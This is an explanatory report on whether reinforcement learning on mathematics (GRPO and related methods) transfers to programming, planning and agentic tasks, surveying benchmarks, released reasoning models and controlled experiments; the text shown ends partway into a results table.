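# Transfer from reinforcement learning on mathematics to general and agentic capabilities

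## How models are trained on mathematics, and how transfer is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning (RL) to make these models better at mathematics. The model writes attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

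Suppose a developer does this with 49,000 problems, all in algebra, number theory and geometry. We would expect the model to get better at number theory. It is less clear why it should get better at repairing a broken program or navigating a shopping website, since none of its rewards depended on either. Some experiments find such gains anyway, while others find no change or a decline. Transfer is any change, positive or negative, that training causes in performance on kinds of tasks it did not include.

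Transfer matters to anyone who wants an AI system for mathematics alone, perhaps because a system that cannot write working software or operate a computer has fewer ways to do damage. The obvious way to build one is to train it only on mathematics, but the system will not stay limited to mathematics if that training also improves its other abilities.

### From raw text to reward

RL on mathematics comes late in a model's training. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge fixed body of text, much of it from the web. By the end of this stage, even a specialised mathematics model has usually been trained on a great deal besides mathematics. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, started from a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained on code, and trained it on another 500 billion tokens. Web pages about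 mathematics made up 56% of that text, code from GitHub 20%, research papers 10%, ordinary web prose 10% and mathematical code 4%. The model had therefore been trained on a lot of code before RL began.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions token by token. Shao and colleagues used 776,000 problems with solutions. Many of these solutions contain a chain of thought, the reasoning text that leads to the final answer.

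People can write such solutions, but it is often cheaper to generate them with a stronger model. A model trained on these generated solutions is called a distilled model. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to generate responses to 47,000 mathematics problems, kept only those that ended in the right answer, and trained a smaller model on them.

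RL needs a way to score what the model writes, but it doesn't need worked solutions. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for RL in which an automatic check does the scoring. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes three such checks: comparing an answer with a known one, running code against tests, and verifying a constraint such as the format of the output. RL on mathematics mostly uses the first.

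The problem set in the example above comes from *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Their checker extracts the model's final boxed answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, with no formatting bonus or length penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also uses correctness as the only reward, on the ground that format rewards can hinder exploration. Mathematical answers are also quick to check. Chen and colleagues needed about 4 seconds to check 1,024 of them, compared with about 552 seconds for the same number of programs.

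These stages can be ordered and combined in different ways, so "base model" here means the model before the training stage under study. For Chen and colleagues, that is a distilled model already good at long reasoning. For Huan and colleagues, it is a pretrained model trained only to predict general text. A gain from RL may mean something different in the two cases.

### One step of GRPO

The usual RL algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek later used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. ("Policy" is the RL term for whatever chooses the outputs, which here is the model.) GRPO scores each attempt at a problem against other attempts at the same problem.

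Say the model makes eight attempts and two come out right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, and their mean is 2/8 = 0.25. For right-or-wrong rewards with *k* correct attempts out of *G*, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation as √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*, which here is √(2 × 6) / 8 = 0.433. The algorithm subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage:

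- each correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. It raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts, with weight 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, with weight 0.58. If six of the eight attempts had been correct, the weights would have been 0.58 for the correct attempts and 1.73 for the wrong ones. As Mroueh points out, a success on a problem the model usually fails therefore gets a large weight, and so does a failure on one it usually solves.

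This calculation uses only eight rewards, each 1 or 0, which do not depend on how the model reached its answers. Every token in a correct attempt gets +1.73, whether the attempt contains an elegant argument, a long detour that the model abandoned, or two mistakes that happened to cancel. If nine steps are good but a slip in the tenth makes the answer wrong, every token gets −0.58, including those in the good steps.

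Bay and Yearick prove that the update for one problem is a contrast between the average correct attempt and the average wrong one, so it strengthens whatever distinguishes the two. That could be a fact about remainders, which is of little use elsewhere, or a habit of checking a result before settling on it, which should also help with a computer program. The network has no part set aside for mathematics, so the change may also affect other tasks, but this isn't guaranteed, and only experiments can show how far it spreads.

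If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the problem produces no update. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups that produce no update at 44% for groups of eight. DAPO, a variant of the algorithm, discards these groups. Dr. GRPO, another variant, addresses a separate issue by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. In the example, this would make the advantages +0.75 and −0.25.

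The method can thus reinforce only successes that the model already achieves some of the time. This is one reason researchers dispute whether RL adds ability or elicits ability that the model gained in earlier training.

GRPO is an on-policy method, which means it trains the model on text that the model itself has just produced. Chen and colleagues keep training strictly on-policy by making only one update per batch of attempts before sampling new ones. When they tried two or four updates per batch, the variety of the model's output collapsed after around 100 steps. SFT on a stronger model's solutions is off-policy, because the text comes from another source and may be quite unlike anything the model would have written. Researchers care about the difference partly because further training can cause forgetting, in which the model loses an ability that the base model had. Huan and colleagues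 suspect that off-policy training is more likely to cause it.

### The tests and the scores

Tasks of the kind a model was trained on are called in-domain and other tasks out-of-domain, but the terms are used loosely. Shao and colleagues ran RL on English mathematics problems and counted a Chinese school mathematics test as out-of-domain. The score on that test rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. When the question is whether training transfers to tasks involving software and websites, a mathematics test is still in-domain.

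A handful of tests recur throughout the research:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 hard problems a year, each with a short answer.
- MATH500 is a set of 500 problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.
- LiveCodeBench asks for programs that solve contest problems. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, date every problem, so that a tester can use only those published after a model's training data ends, and they run each program against about 17 tests on average.
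- GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Most researchers use a subset called Diamond.
- ACPBench, by Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, asks questions about actions and plans, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation or whether a sequence of actions reaches a goal.
- IFEval measures obedience to instructions that a program can verify. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts with demands such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas.
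- BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, asks a model to call software functions in response to a user's request. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, also test whether it refrains when it should.

Small tests give noisy scores. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Chen and colleagues average over 64 attempts per problem, and Huan and colleagues average over 10.

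Another measure based on repeated attempts is Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When *k* is large, a model can score high even if it rarely succeeds on any single try. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. A model can therefore improve a great deal at Pass@1 while its Pass@64 barely changes, and researchers on both sides of the elicitation dispute rely on this comparison.

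Huan and colleagues condense transfer into a single figure, the Transferability Index. For each test they take the gain over the base model as a fraction of the base model's score. They average these relative gains over a group of tests, then divide by the average relative gain on mathematics:

Transferability Index = (average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics) × 100%

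A positive value means that the other tests improved on average, provided that mathematics did. The size of the value is harder to interpret. One of their models, trained by SFT on short solutions from a stronger model, scores +741.5 on a group of four tests of non-mathematical reasoning. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.7% to 23.5%, its score on a medical test fell slightly, and its GPQA score rose modestly. Nearly all of the index comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of almost 550%. The index divides by the gain on mathematics, which was only about 18%.

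The 10.7% is suspiciously low. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the pretrained base model probably failed, at least some of the time, to answer in a form that the scoring program could read. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning the answer format. A large gain from such a low start deserves some distrust, and the scores on the separate tests are a safer guide than the index.

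### From planning questions to action

Claims about "planning", "tool use" and "agents" can refer to three different achievements, and a gain in one does not necessarily bring a gain in another.

In the most modest tests of agentic ability, the model answers questions about plans. In one ACPBench example, eight people each hold an object, and the model must choose by letter which of four proposed swaps is possible. Huan and colleagues describe ACPBench as covering "agent planning", but the model takes no actions in it. One of its 13 settings comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a program must carry out chores such as finding a pan and putting it on a table. In ACPBench, the model only answers written questions about that household. Kokel and colleagues also warn that an agent that reaches its goal has not necessarily shown that it can plan.

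A model can also use a tool while solving a mathematics problem. Shao and colleagues let their model write a Python program and use its output. The model has to decide what to compute and write code that runs, which it doesn't have to do when it works only in text. But the tool only supplies information and doesn't change the problem, and the task still ends with an answer that a checker can mark right or wrong.

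Acting over many steps in an environment is harder. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the difference formally. In ordinary RL on a language model, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, as in the GRPO step above, however long the chain of thought. In an agentic task, the model sees only part of the situation and chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, and some of its actions change the environment. Errors can therefore accumulate. If a model chooses correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent and can't be repaired, it gets through 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. Real environments often allow recovery, but recovering is a further skill that a test with a single reply cannot measure.

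The third version of BFCL has 3,951 single-turn cases and 1,000 multi-turn cases, according to *LoopTool* (2025). In single-turn cases, a scorer can compare the model's function call with a reference call. In multi-turn cases, it checks the state of the system after each turn to see whether the calls had the right effect. Patil and colleagues found that the best models did very well on single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long sequences of decisions. A model's overall BFCL score may therefore rise only because it makes better single calls, even if it is no better at acting over many steps.

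## Observations of released reasoning models

Companies announcing reasoning models tend to report gains in mathematics, programming and science together. These announcements are the best-known evidence that RL has broad effects. They are much weaker evidence of transfer from mathematics, because the companies also trained on other subjects or did not disclose what they trained on.

### What the developers reported

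In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained by RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier general-purpose model. o1 scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, and 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 50.6%. In simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th.

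The science gains from GPT-4o to o1 were uneven. Physics rose from 59.5% to 92.8%, chemistry from 40.2% to 64.7%, and biology only from 61.6% to 69.2%. Better mathematical skill could explain this order, since physics questions usually need the most calculation, but so could training on physics problems, and OpenAI did not disclose which problems it used. It also did not name o1's base model, so some of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 may have existed before RL began.

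OpenAI also trained o1 further on programming. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,673 to 1,807, so o1 still had room to improve from more programming practice. When people compared anonymous answers, they strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks.

DeepSeek disclosed far more when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The company trained R1-Zero by applying RL to a pretrained base model with no SFT first, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It trained R1 by alternating SFT and RL over several stages.

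The reasoning problems in DeepSeek's RL data included:

- 26,000 in mathematics
- 17,000 in programming
- 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and related subjects
- 15,000 in logic.

Mathematics made up about a third of the reasoning problems in DeepSeek's training data. The programming data also included bugs from real software projects, and the science questions were mostly in chemistry, biology and physics, the three subjects that GPQA covers. Because the training included these subjects, R1-Zero's 75.8% on GPQA Diamond isn't evidence that training on mathematics alone improves science. In R1's last stage, DeepSeek also added 66,000 general prompts to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

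By late 2025, scores were much higher. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites 100% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2025, about 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on GPQA Diamond, and 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. These scores come from three different models, and without a breakdown of the training data, they are no more informative about transfer than o1's were.

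### What a mixed training set hides

Suppose a company trains a model on mathematics and programming together, and the model improves at both. The gain in programming could come from the programming problems, from the mathematics problems, or from a habit that either set would have taught, such as checking one's work. The final scores would look the same in each case.

Comparing many models doesn't remove the problem. A company with good mathematics data probably also has good programming data, a strong base model and plenty of computing power. Mathematics and programming skills would then rise together across models even if neither affected the other.

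Released models are better at disproving general claims. One model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at some other task is enough to show that the first ability doesn't guarantee the second. DeepSeek's own results contain such cases. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give scores in per cent for R1-Zero and for each stage in the making of R1:

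| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero and the final R1 score almost the same on AIME, but R1 scores more than four times as high on Aider-Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages. Guo and colleagues attribute the jump at the second SFT stage to the general text and software-engineering data they added there. During the first RL stage, AIME rose by 15 points, while IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, barely moved.

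R1 also had two weaknesses that matter for agentic tasks. Its RL on mathematics and programming did not teach it to use tools such as search engines or calculators, although it solved nearly 80% of AIME problems. It was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek-V3, the company's previous model. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little RL on software engineering because each evaluation takes so long. They expected targeted training to fix both problems.

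Positive results are harder to interpret. Aider-Polyglot rose from 6.7% to 25.6% during the first RL stage, but the training data included thousands of programs to write and repair as well as mathematics, so the gain may not be transfer from mathematics.

### The audit by Huan and colleagues

Models with a known base model and known training data allow a better comparison. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, and sorted their tests into three groups of four:

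- **Mathematics:** MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.
- **Other reasoning:** LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond, ACPBench and HeadQA, which uses exam questions for healthcare specialists.
- **Non-reasoning:** IFEval, CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time) and HaluEval (telling factual statements from invented ones).

Huan and colleagues calculate the Transferability Index for each of the last two groups by dividing the average relative gain on that group by the average relative gain on mathematics.

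S1.1-7B is an SFT model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that was already trained to follow instructions. Its relative changes on the four mathematics tests were +94%, +37%, +4% and −3%, an average of about +33%. On the other reasoning tests they were +77% for GPQA, −67% for LiveCodeBench, −36% for ACPBench and −7% for HeadQA, an average of about −8%. Dividing −8.4 by 33.1 gives an index of about −25%. The index combines a large gain on GPQA, a science test, with the loss of two thirds of the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

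Huan and colleagues conclude that most models that succeed at mathematics fail to carry their gains over to other domains. Their results for the separate groups are more mixed than that. They give indices for 15 distinct models, nine trained by SFT and six by RL:

| Training method | Models | Positive index, other reasoning | Positive index, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| RL | 6 | 6 | 5 |

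The failures are nearly all in the non-reasoning group. In the group with programming, science and planning questions, 14 of the 15 models have a positive index. That group is more relevant to whether a mathematical system will stay weak at technical work, and its results suggest that such a system may not.

The SFT and RL models differed in starting point as well as training method, so the pattern by training method may partly reflect where they started. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-trained models, while all six RL models began as pretrained base models. Instruction-trained models start with much higher scores on tests like IFEval, so their scores can fall further. On IFEval, OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0% to 47.7%, while SimpleRL-7B, an RL model, rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. These changes look like severe forgetting and mild transfer, but the two models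 finished with nearly the same score. On LiveCodeBench, OpenThinker2-7B scored 55.6% and SimpleRL-7B scored 14.7%.

Some of the losses are also too large to plausibly reflect lost knowledge. OpenThinker2-7B scored 0.1% on HaluEval, down from 64.6% for its base model. Guessing whether statements were factual would score far higher. The model probably wrote long reasoning from which the scoring program could not extract an answer. That is a defect for a user who needs an answer in a fixed form, but it doesn't mean the model can no longer recognise an invented statement.

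One pair of models in the audit shares a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. General-Reasoner was trained from it with RL, and Huan and colleagues trained a counterpart with SFT. RL raised the IFEval score from 69.2% to 72.0% and the LiveCodeBench score from 29.7% to 32.9%, while SFT lowered them to 31.7% and 19.7%. This supports their view that the training method matters, although the training data covered subjects such as chemistry and business as well as mathematics. They then compared the two methods in a controlled experiment on mathematics alone.

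The separate scores of models trained by RL on mathematics tell us more about transfer than the index does. Here are three of them, with the base model's score in per cent before each arrow:

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | ACPBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-7B | 3.3 → 15.7 | 7.8 → 14.7 | 37.5 → 29.3 | 26.8 → 35.4 | 47.4 → 48.4 |
| SimpleRL-14B | 8.0 → 11.3 | 15.3 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 39.1 | 30.2 → 60.4 | 57.2 → 63.1 |
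| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 10.7 → 57.0 | 28.6 → 52.6 | 33.8 → 52.5 | 42.1 → 86.1 | 83.8 → 59.8 |

All three models improved on programming and planning questions. On science questions, the two smaller models got worse and the largest got much better. Instruction following showed roughly the opposite pattern.

All three started as pretrained base models, which often answer badly because they haven't yet been trained to answer questions. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of the 32-billion-parameter model scores 49.0% on LiveCodeBench, not far below DAPO-Qwen-32B's 52.6%. Its 7-billion-parameter version scores 32.9%, more than twice SimpleRL-7B's score. So RL on mathematics may have brought out programming ability that ordinary instruction training would also have brought out. Either way, someone who wants a narrow system gets a model that programs better than it did before.

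The index obscures much of this. DAPO-Qwen-32B gained 24 points on LiveCodeBench and 44 on ACPBench, but its index for other reasoning is only 15.8 because the index divides by the average relative gain in mathematics, which was 385%. A SimpleRL model with 1.5 billion parameters has an index of 93.7, although its LiveCodeBench score rose only from 0.4% to 0.6%. The formula also fails when a base model scores zero, as two of the base models do on AIME.

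### Eighteen models and their base models

Hu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by choosing their models more strictly. They began with 466 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, whose descriptions mentioned reasoning or chain of thought and which had at least ten likes in April 2025. They used a language model and then a manual check to narrow these to 31 trained with RL. From those, they picked 12 with published training data, between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and a base model that could already follow simple instructions. They then added one more model and the larger versions of those already chosen, for a total of 18.

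They ran each model and its base model on 16 tests: four in mathematics, seven in programming, and five that depend on knowledge of medicine, law, finance or facts in tables. They measured the change in accuracy in percentage points and weighted each test by the number of answers it contributed.

On average, the models gained 2.87 points on tests in their training domains and lost 3.19 points on tests in other domains. But individual models varied widely outside their training domains, with one losing 27.89 points and another gaining 24.34.

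The largest loss and the largest gain both came from models trained on subjects other than mathematics. Fino1-8B, which lost 27.89 points, was trained on finance. Its score on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, fell from 61.1% to 28.7%, and it got worse at finance too. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-14B, which gained 24.34 points, was trained on programming. Its base model scored 4.3% on TabFact, which asks whether a statement about a table is true. Guessing would give about 50%, so the base model was mostly failing to produce a usable answer. After RL the score was 64.7%, and much of that gain must come from answering in the right form.

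Performance outside the training domains can also fall. Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on mathematics and programming, dropped by an average of 26.41 points outside those two domains. On TabFact, it fell from 64.2% to 7.1%. Random guessing would score about 50% on true-or-false questions, so bad reasoning alone does not explain the drop.

Only five of the 18 models were trained on mathematics alone, so the overall average is a poor guide to them. Their changes, in percentage points, were:

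| Model | Base model | Mathematics | All other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +5.40 | +1.67 |
| STILL-3-1.5B-preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +4.31 | −1.33 |
| Open-RS3 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| OREAL-7B | OREAL-7B-SFT | −0.41 | +8.44 |
| OREAL-32B | OREAL-32B-SFT | +0.61 | −0.04 |

The simple average of the last column is +1.7, compared with −3.19 for all 18 models. Without OREAL-7B, the column's average is almost zero.

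Hu and colleagues report that the mathematics-only models gained 2.18 points on mathematics and 4.77 on programming. They take the larger gain in programming as a sign that the two subjects share patterns of reasoning. OREAL-7B's results cast doubt on this. Its score on MBPP, a set of easy programming problems, rose from 20.4% to 80.9%, by far the largest gain on any programming test among the five models. But it did slightly worse at mathematics than its base model, so it had no mathematical gain to transfer. It seems more likely that the base model, which scored only 8.6% on TabFact, had trouble answering non-mathematical questions in the expected form, and that RL partly fixed this.

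The three models with the same base model can be compared more directly. DeepScaleR improved on all seven programming tests, including a rise from 17.5% to 23.0% on LiveCodeBench. STILL-3 gained nearly as much in mathematics but improved on only one programming test. Open-RS3 improved on two, both by less than a point, and gained nothing in mathematics. All three started from identical parameters and trained on the same subject, so the different results must come from the choice of problems, the details of the training or chance. DeepScaleR's results suggest that training on mathematics can improve programming in a small model, though STILL-3's results show that it doesn't always do so.

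Models trained on mathematics, programming or both showed less sign of transfer to professional knowledge. Their scores on the tests of medicine, law, finance and facts in tables changed by an average of −0.27 points. Hu and colleagues explain this by the structure of the reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 tasks from the tests, and a second model labelled each step as planning, calculation, checking and so on. They then compared the mixtures of steps using the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero for identical mixtures. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge tests, and 0.69 between programming and the knowledge tests.

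The first of these numbers fits their explanation well. The other two fit less well, because by those measures mathematics is much closer to the knowledge tests than programming is. A model outside the study produced all the reasoning, so the numbers describe how one strong model approaches the tasks, not what the 18 models learned. Because the released models had mixed training data, Hu and colleagues also trained their own models on single domains.

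### Logic puzzles and models focused on mathematics

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared released models focused on mathematics with a model they had trained on a broader mixture. Their data set, Guru, has about 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics (54,400 problems), programming, science, logic, predicting what programs do, and reading tables. All the models were trained with RL directly from Qwen2.5 base models, and the team tested them with the same software and settings.

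These are the scores, in per cent, of their 32-billion-parameter model and of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model of the same size:

| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Guru 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.50 | 34.89 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.67 | 50.63 |
| LiveCodeBench | 22.04 | 29.30 |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 63.30 | 82.00 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.54 | 45.21 |
| IFEval | 38.26 | 55.45 |

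Open-Reasoner-Zero almost never solves Zebra puzzles, which give clues about a row of houses, such as who lives next to whom, and ask for a complete list of who lives where and owns what. It seems that a strong mathematical reasoner should be able to solve them, since they require careful deduction and no special knowledge.

Guru scores 45.21% on Zebra puzzles and Open-Reasoner-Zero scores 0.54%, but Guru's training data contains thousands of these puzzles, so its score reflects practice on the task rather than better general reasoning. Open-Reasoner-Zero's score is surprisingly low because the scorer gives partial credit, and a complete grid filled in at random would normally have some correct entries. The model may be failing to produce a complete grid in the required form, perhaps because it runs out of space. Even so, its mathematics training did not help it produce an answer to an unfamiliar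 kind of puzzle.

IFEval is a fairer test of breadth, since Guru has no training data for it. Guru 32B beats Open-Reasoner-Zero by 17 points on IFEval, but SimpleRL 32B, another mathematics-focused model, scores 55.27%, about the same as Guru. A focus on mathematics alone therefore can't explain the gap between Guru and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Open-Reasoner-Zero beats Guru on GPQA, even though Guru's training data includes science problems.

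Cheng and colleagues do not give the base models' scores alongside these results. The comparison therefore shows which training mixture led to the better model on each test, but not whether Open-Reasoner-Zero's training raised or lowered its programming score. The model could have improved a great deal since pretraining and still trail Guru by seven points on LiveCodeBench.

Base-model scores from another study can't safely replace missing ones, because testing conditions vary too much. On MATH500, Huan and colleagues measured 69.8% for the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL model, while Cheng and colleagues measured 87.0%. That difference is about six times the average gain from RL that Hu and colleagues found in the subject a model was trained on.

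## Controlled experiments from mathematics to programming

One way to avoid these problems is to test a model on programming, train it on mathematics alone, and test it again under the same conditions. If its score rises, programming practice can't be the cause, because that stage of training included none. Companies and universities ran several such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Programming scores usually rose, in one case by more than three quarters as much as with programming practice, but in some experiments they fell.

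### Gains from mathematics alone

Mistral, a French AI company, ran the experiment in both directions for *Magistral* (2025), a report on its first reasoning models. It trained one copy of a 24-billion-parameter model by RL on mathematics only, and another on programming only. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| After RL on mathematics | 62.5 | 38.3 |
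| After RL on programming | 49.7 | 42.7 |

Training on mathematics raised the LiveCodeBench score by 15.6 points, compared with 20.0 points for training on programming. Training on programming raised the AIME score by 17.5 points, compared with 30.3 points for training on mathematics.

Practice with the answer format probably doesn't explain the programming gain. Mistral's reward required a boxed answer in mathematics and a block of code in programming, so the mathematics run gave the model no practice at presenting a program. But both responses needed a section of reasoning before the answer, and the model may have improved at programming because it learned to reason at length before answering. Mistral describes the model only as the "starting checkpoint" and does not specify whether it already did this before the run.

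*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports a more lopsided result for a different skill, picking the best of several candidate solutions. Training on picking mathematics solutions also improved the choice of programs, but training on picking programs helped little with mathematics. One proposed reason is that rewards for programs are less reliable, since a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests and a correct one can fail because of a formatting error.

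Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA started from distilled models that already reasoned at length. Programs take much longer to check than mathematical answers, so they trained on the two subjects separately to save time. They had not set out to study transfer, but they noticed that the mathematics stages had also improved the models' programming.

Chen and colleagues began with three stages of training on mathematics, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000 and 24,000 tokens per response. They added a fourth, with a limit of about 32,000, after training on programming. In the first stage, the 7-billion-parameter model had to compress its reasoning, and its accuracy fell and took 1,000 to 2,000 training steps to recover. Once the limit doubled, its average response grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 55% to 62%. For the third stage, they kept only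 problems that the model solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts. That left about 2,200 of the original 49,000, and training on these worked better than training on the full set.

By the end of the third stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench had risen from 37.6% to 44.4%, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 53.1% to 58.6% (Chen and colleagues also give this final score as 58.9%). These scores are for version 5 of the test, which has problems from August 2024 to February 2025. On version 6, which has problems from the following three months, the gains were only 3.5 and 3.0 points. These smaller gains deserve at least as much weight, because the newer problems are less likely to have appeared in the models' earlier training data.

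Chen and colleagues then trained the same models on programming. This added another 7.4 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one on version 5, and changed their AIME scores by no more than a point. Training on programming also produced a higher final score when it started from the mathematics-trained model, so mathematics is a useful first stage for developers who want a model that programs well.

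A distilled model might gain from RL on mathematics only because its earlier training in programming was poor. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), an overlapping NVIDIA team, tested a stronger starting point in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with SFT on solutions to 247,000 mathematics problems and 136,000 programming problems. RL on mathematics alone then raised its LiveCodeBench score from 48.8% to 53.5% on version 5 and from 43.8% to 48.0% on version 6. Most of the programming gain came in the 16,000-token stage, when the mathematics scores were also rising quickly.

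Liu, Yang and colleagues also list two mathematics-only models from other developers, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and AReal-boba-RL-7B. Both started from the same distilled model as Chen and colleagues' smaller one. Here are all six models, with the score before RL to the left of each arrow:

| Model after RL on mathematics | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's 24B model | 32.2 → 62.5 | 22.7 → 38.3 |
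| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 69.7 → 76.6 | 53.1 → 58.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 55.5 → 65.9 | 37.6 → 44.4 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B | 62.0 → 71.4 | 48.8 → 53.5 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 55.5 → 69.8 | 37.6 → 43.6 |
| AReal-boba-RL-7B | 55.5 → 61.9 | 37.6 → 34.3 |

Skywork's model improved about as much at programming as NVIDIA's. The AReal model improved by 6 points in mathematics but lost 3 in programming, despite the same starting point. The largest model in the table has 24 billion parameters, so it is an open question whether models the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, would gain as much.

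### A misleading comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues compare their 14-billion-parameter model with OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which was trained by SFT on mathematics alone. OpenMath-Nemotron-14B scores 76.3% on AIME 2024, almost the same as their model after its first three mathematics stages, but only 19.3% on LiveCodeBench. They present this as a sign that RL carries over to other subjects, while SFT on one subject often damages performance on others.

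The two models had very different training histories, however. Chen and colleagues started with a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It already scored 53.1% on LiveCodeBench, so their RL had to preserve and extend an existing programming ability. OpenMath-Nemotron learned its long reasoning only from mathematics solutions, so it may never have had that ability.

Chen and colleagues also give no LiveCodeBench score for OpenMath-Nemotron's starting model, so the 19.3% after SFT could be a loss, a gain or no change. Huan and colleagues measured 15.3% for a pretrained base model with 14 billion parameters. If OpenMath-Nemotron started near that level, SFT on mathematics slightly improved its programming. The training data also differed. OpenMath-Nemotron learned from worked solutions by stronger models, while Chen and colleagues used 49,000 problems with only final answers. A fair test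 would apply both methods to the same starting model and the same problems.

### When programming gets worse

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that RL on mathematics often lowered programming scores. They trained the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Some runs used 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a general mathematics collection. Others used 10,000 Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once, and a third set of runs used both.

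They tested programming with MBPP and with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions to complete. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Starting model | RL data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
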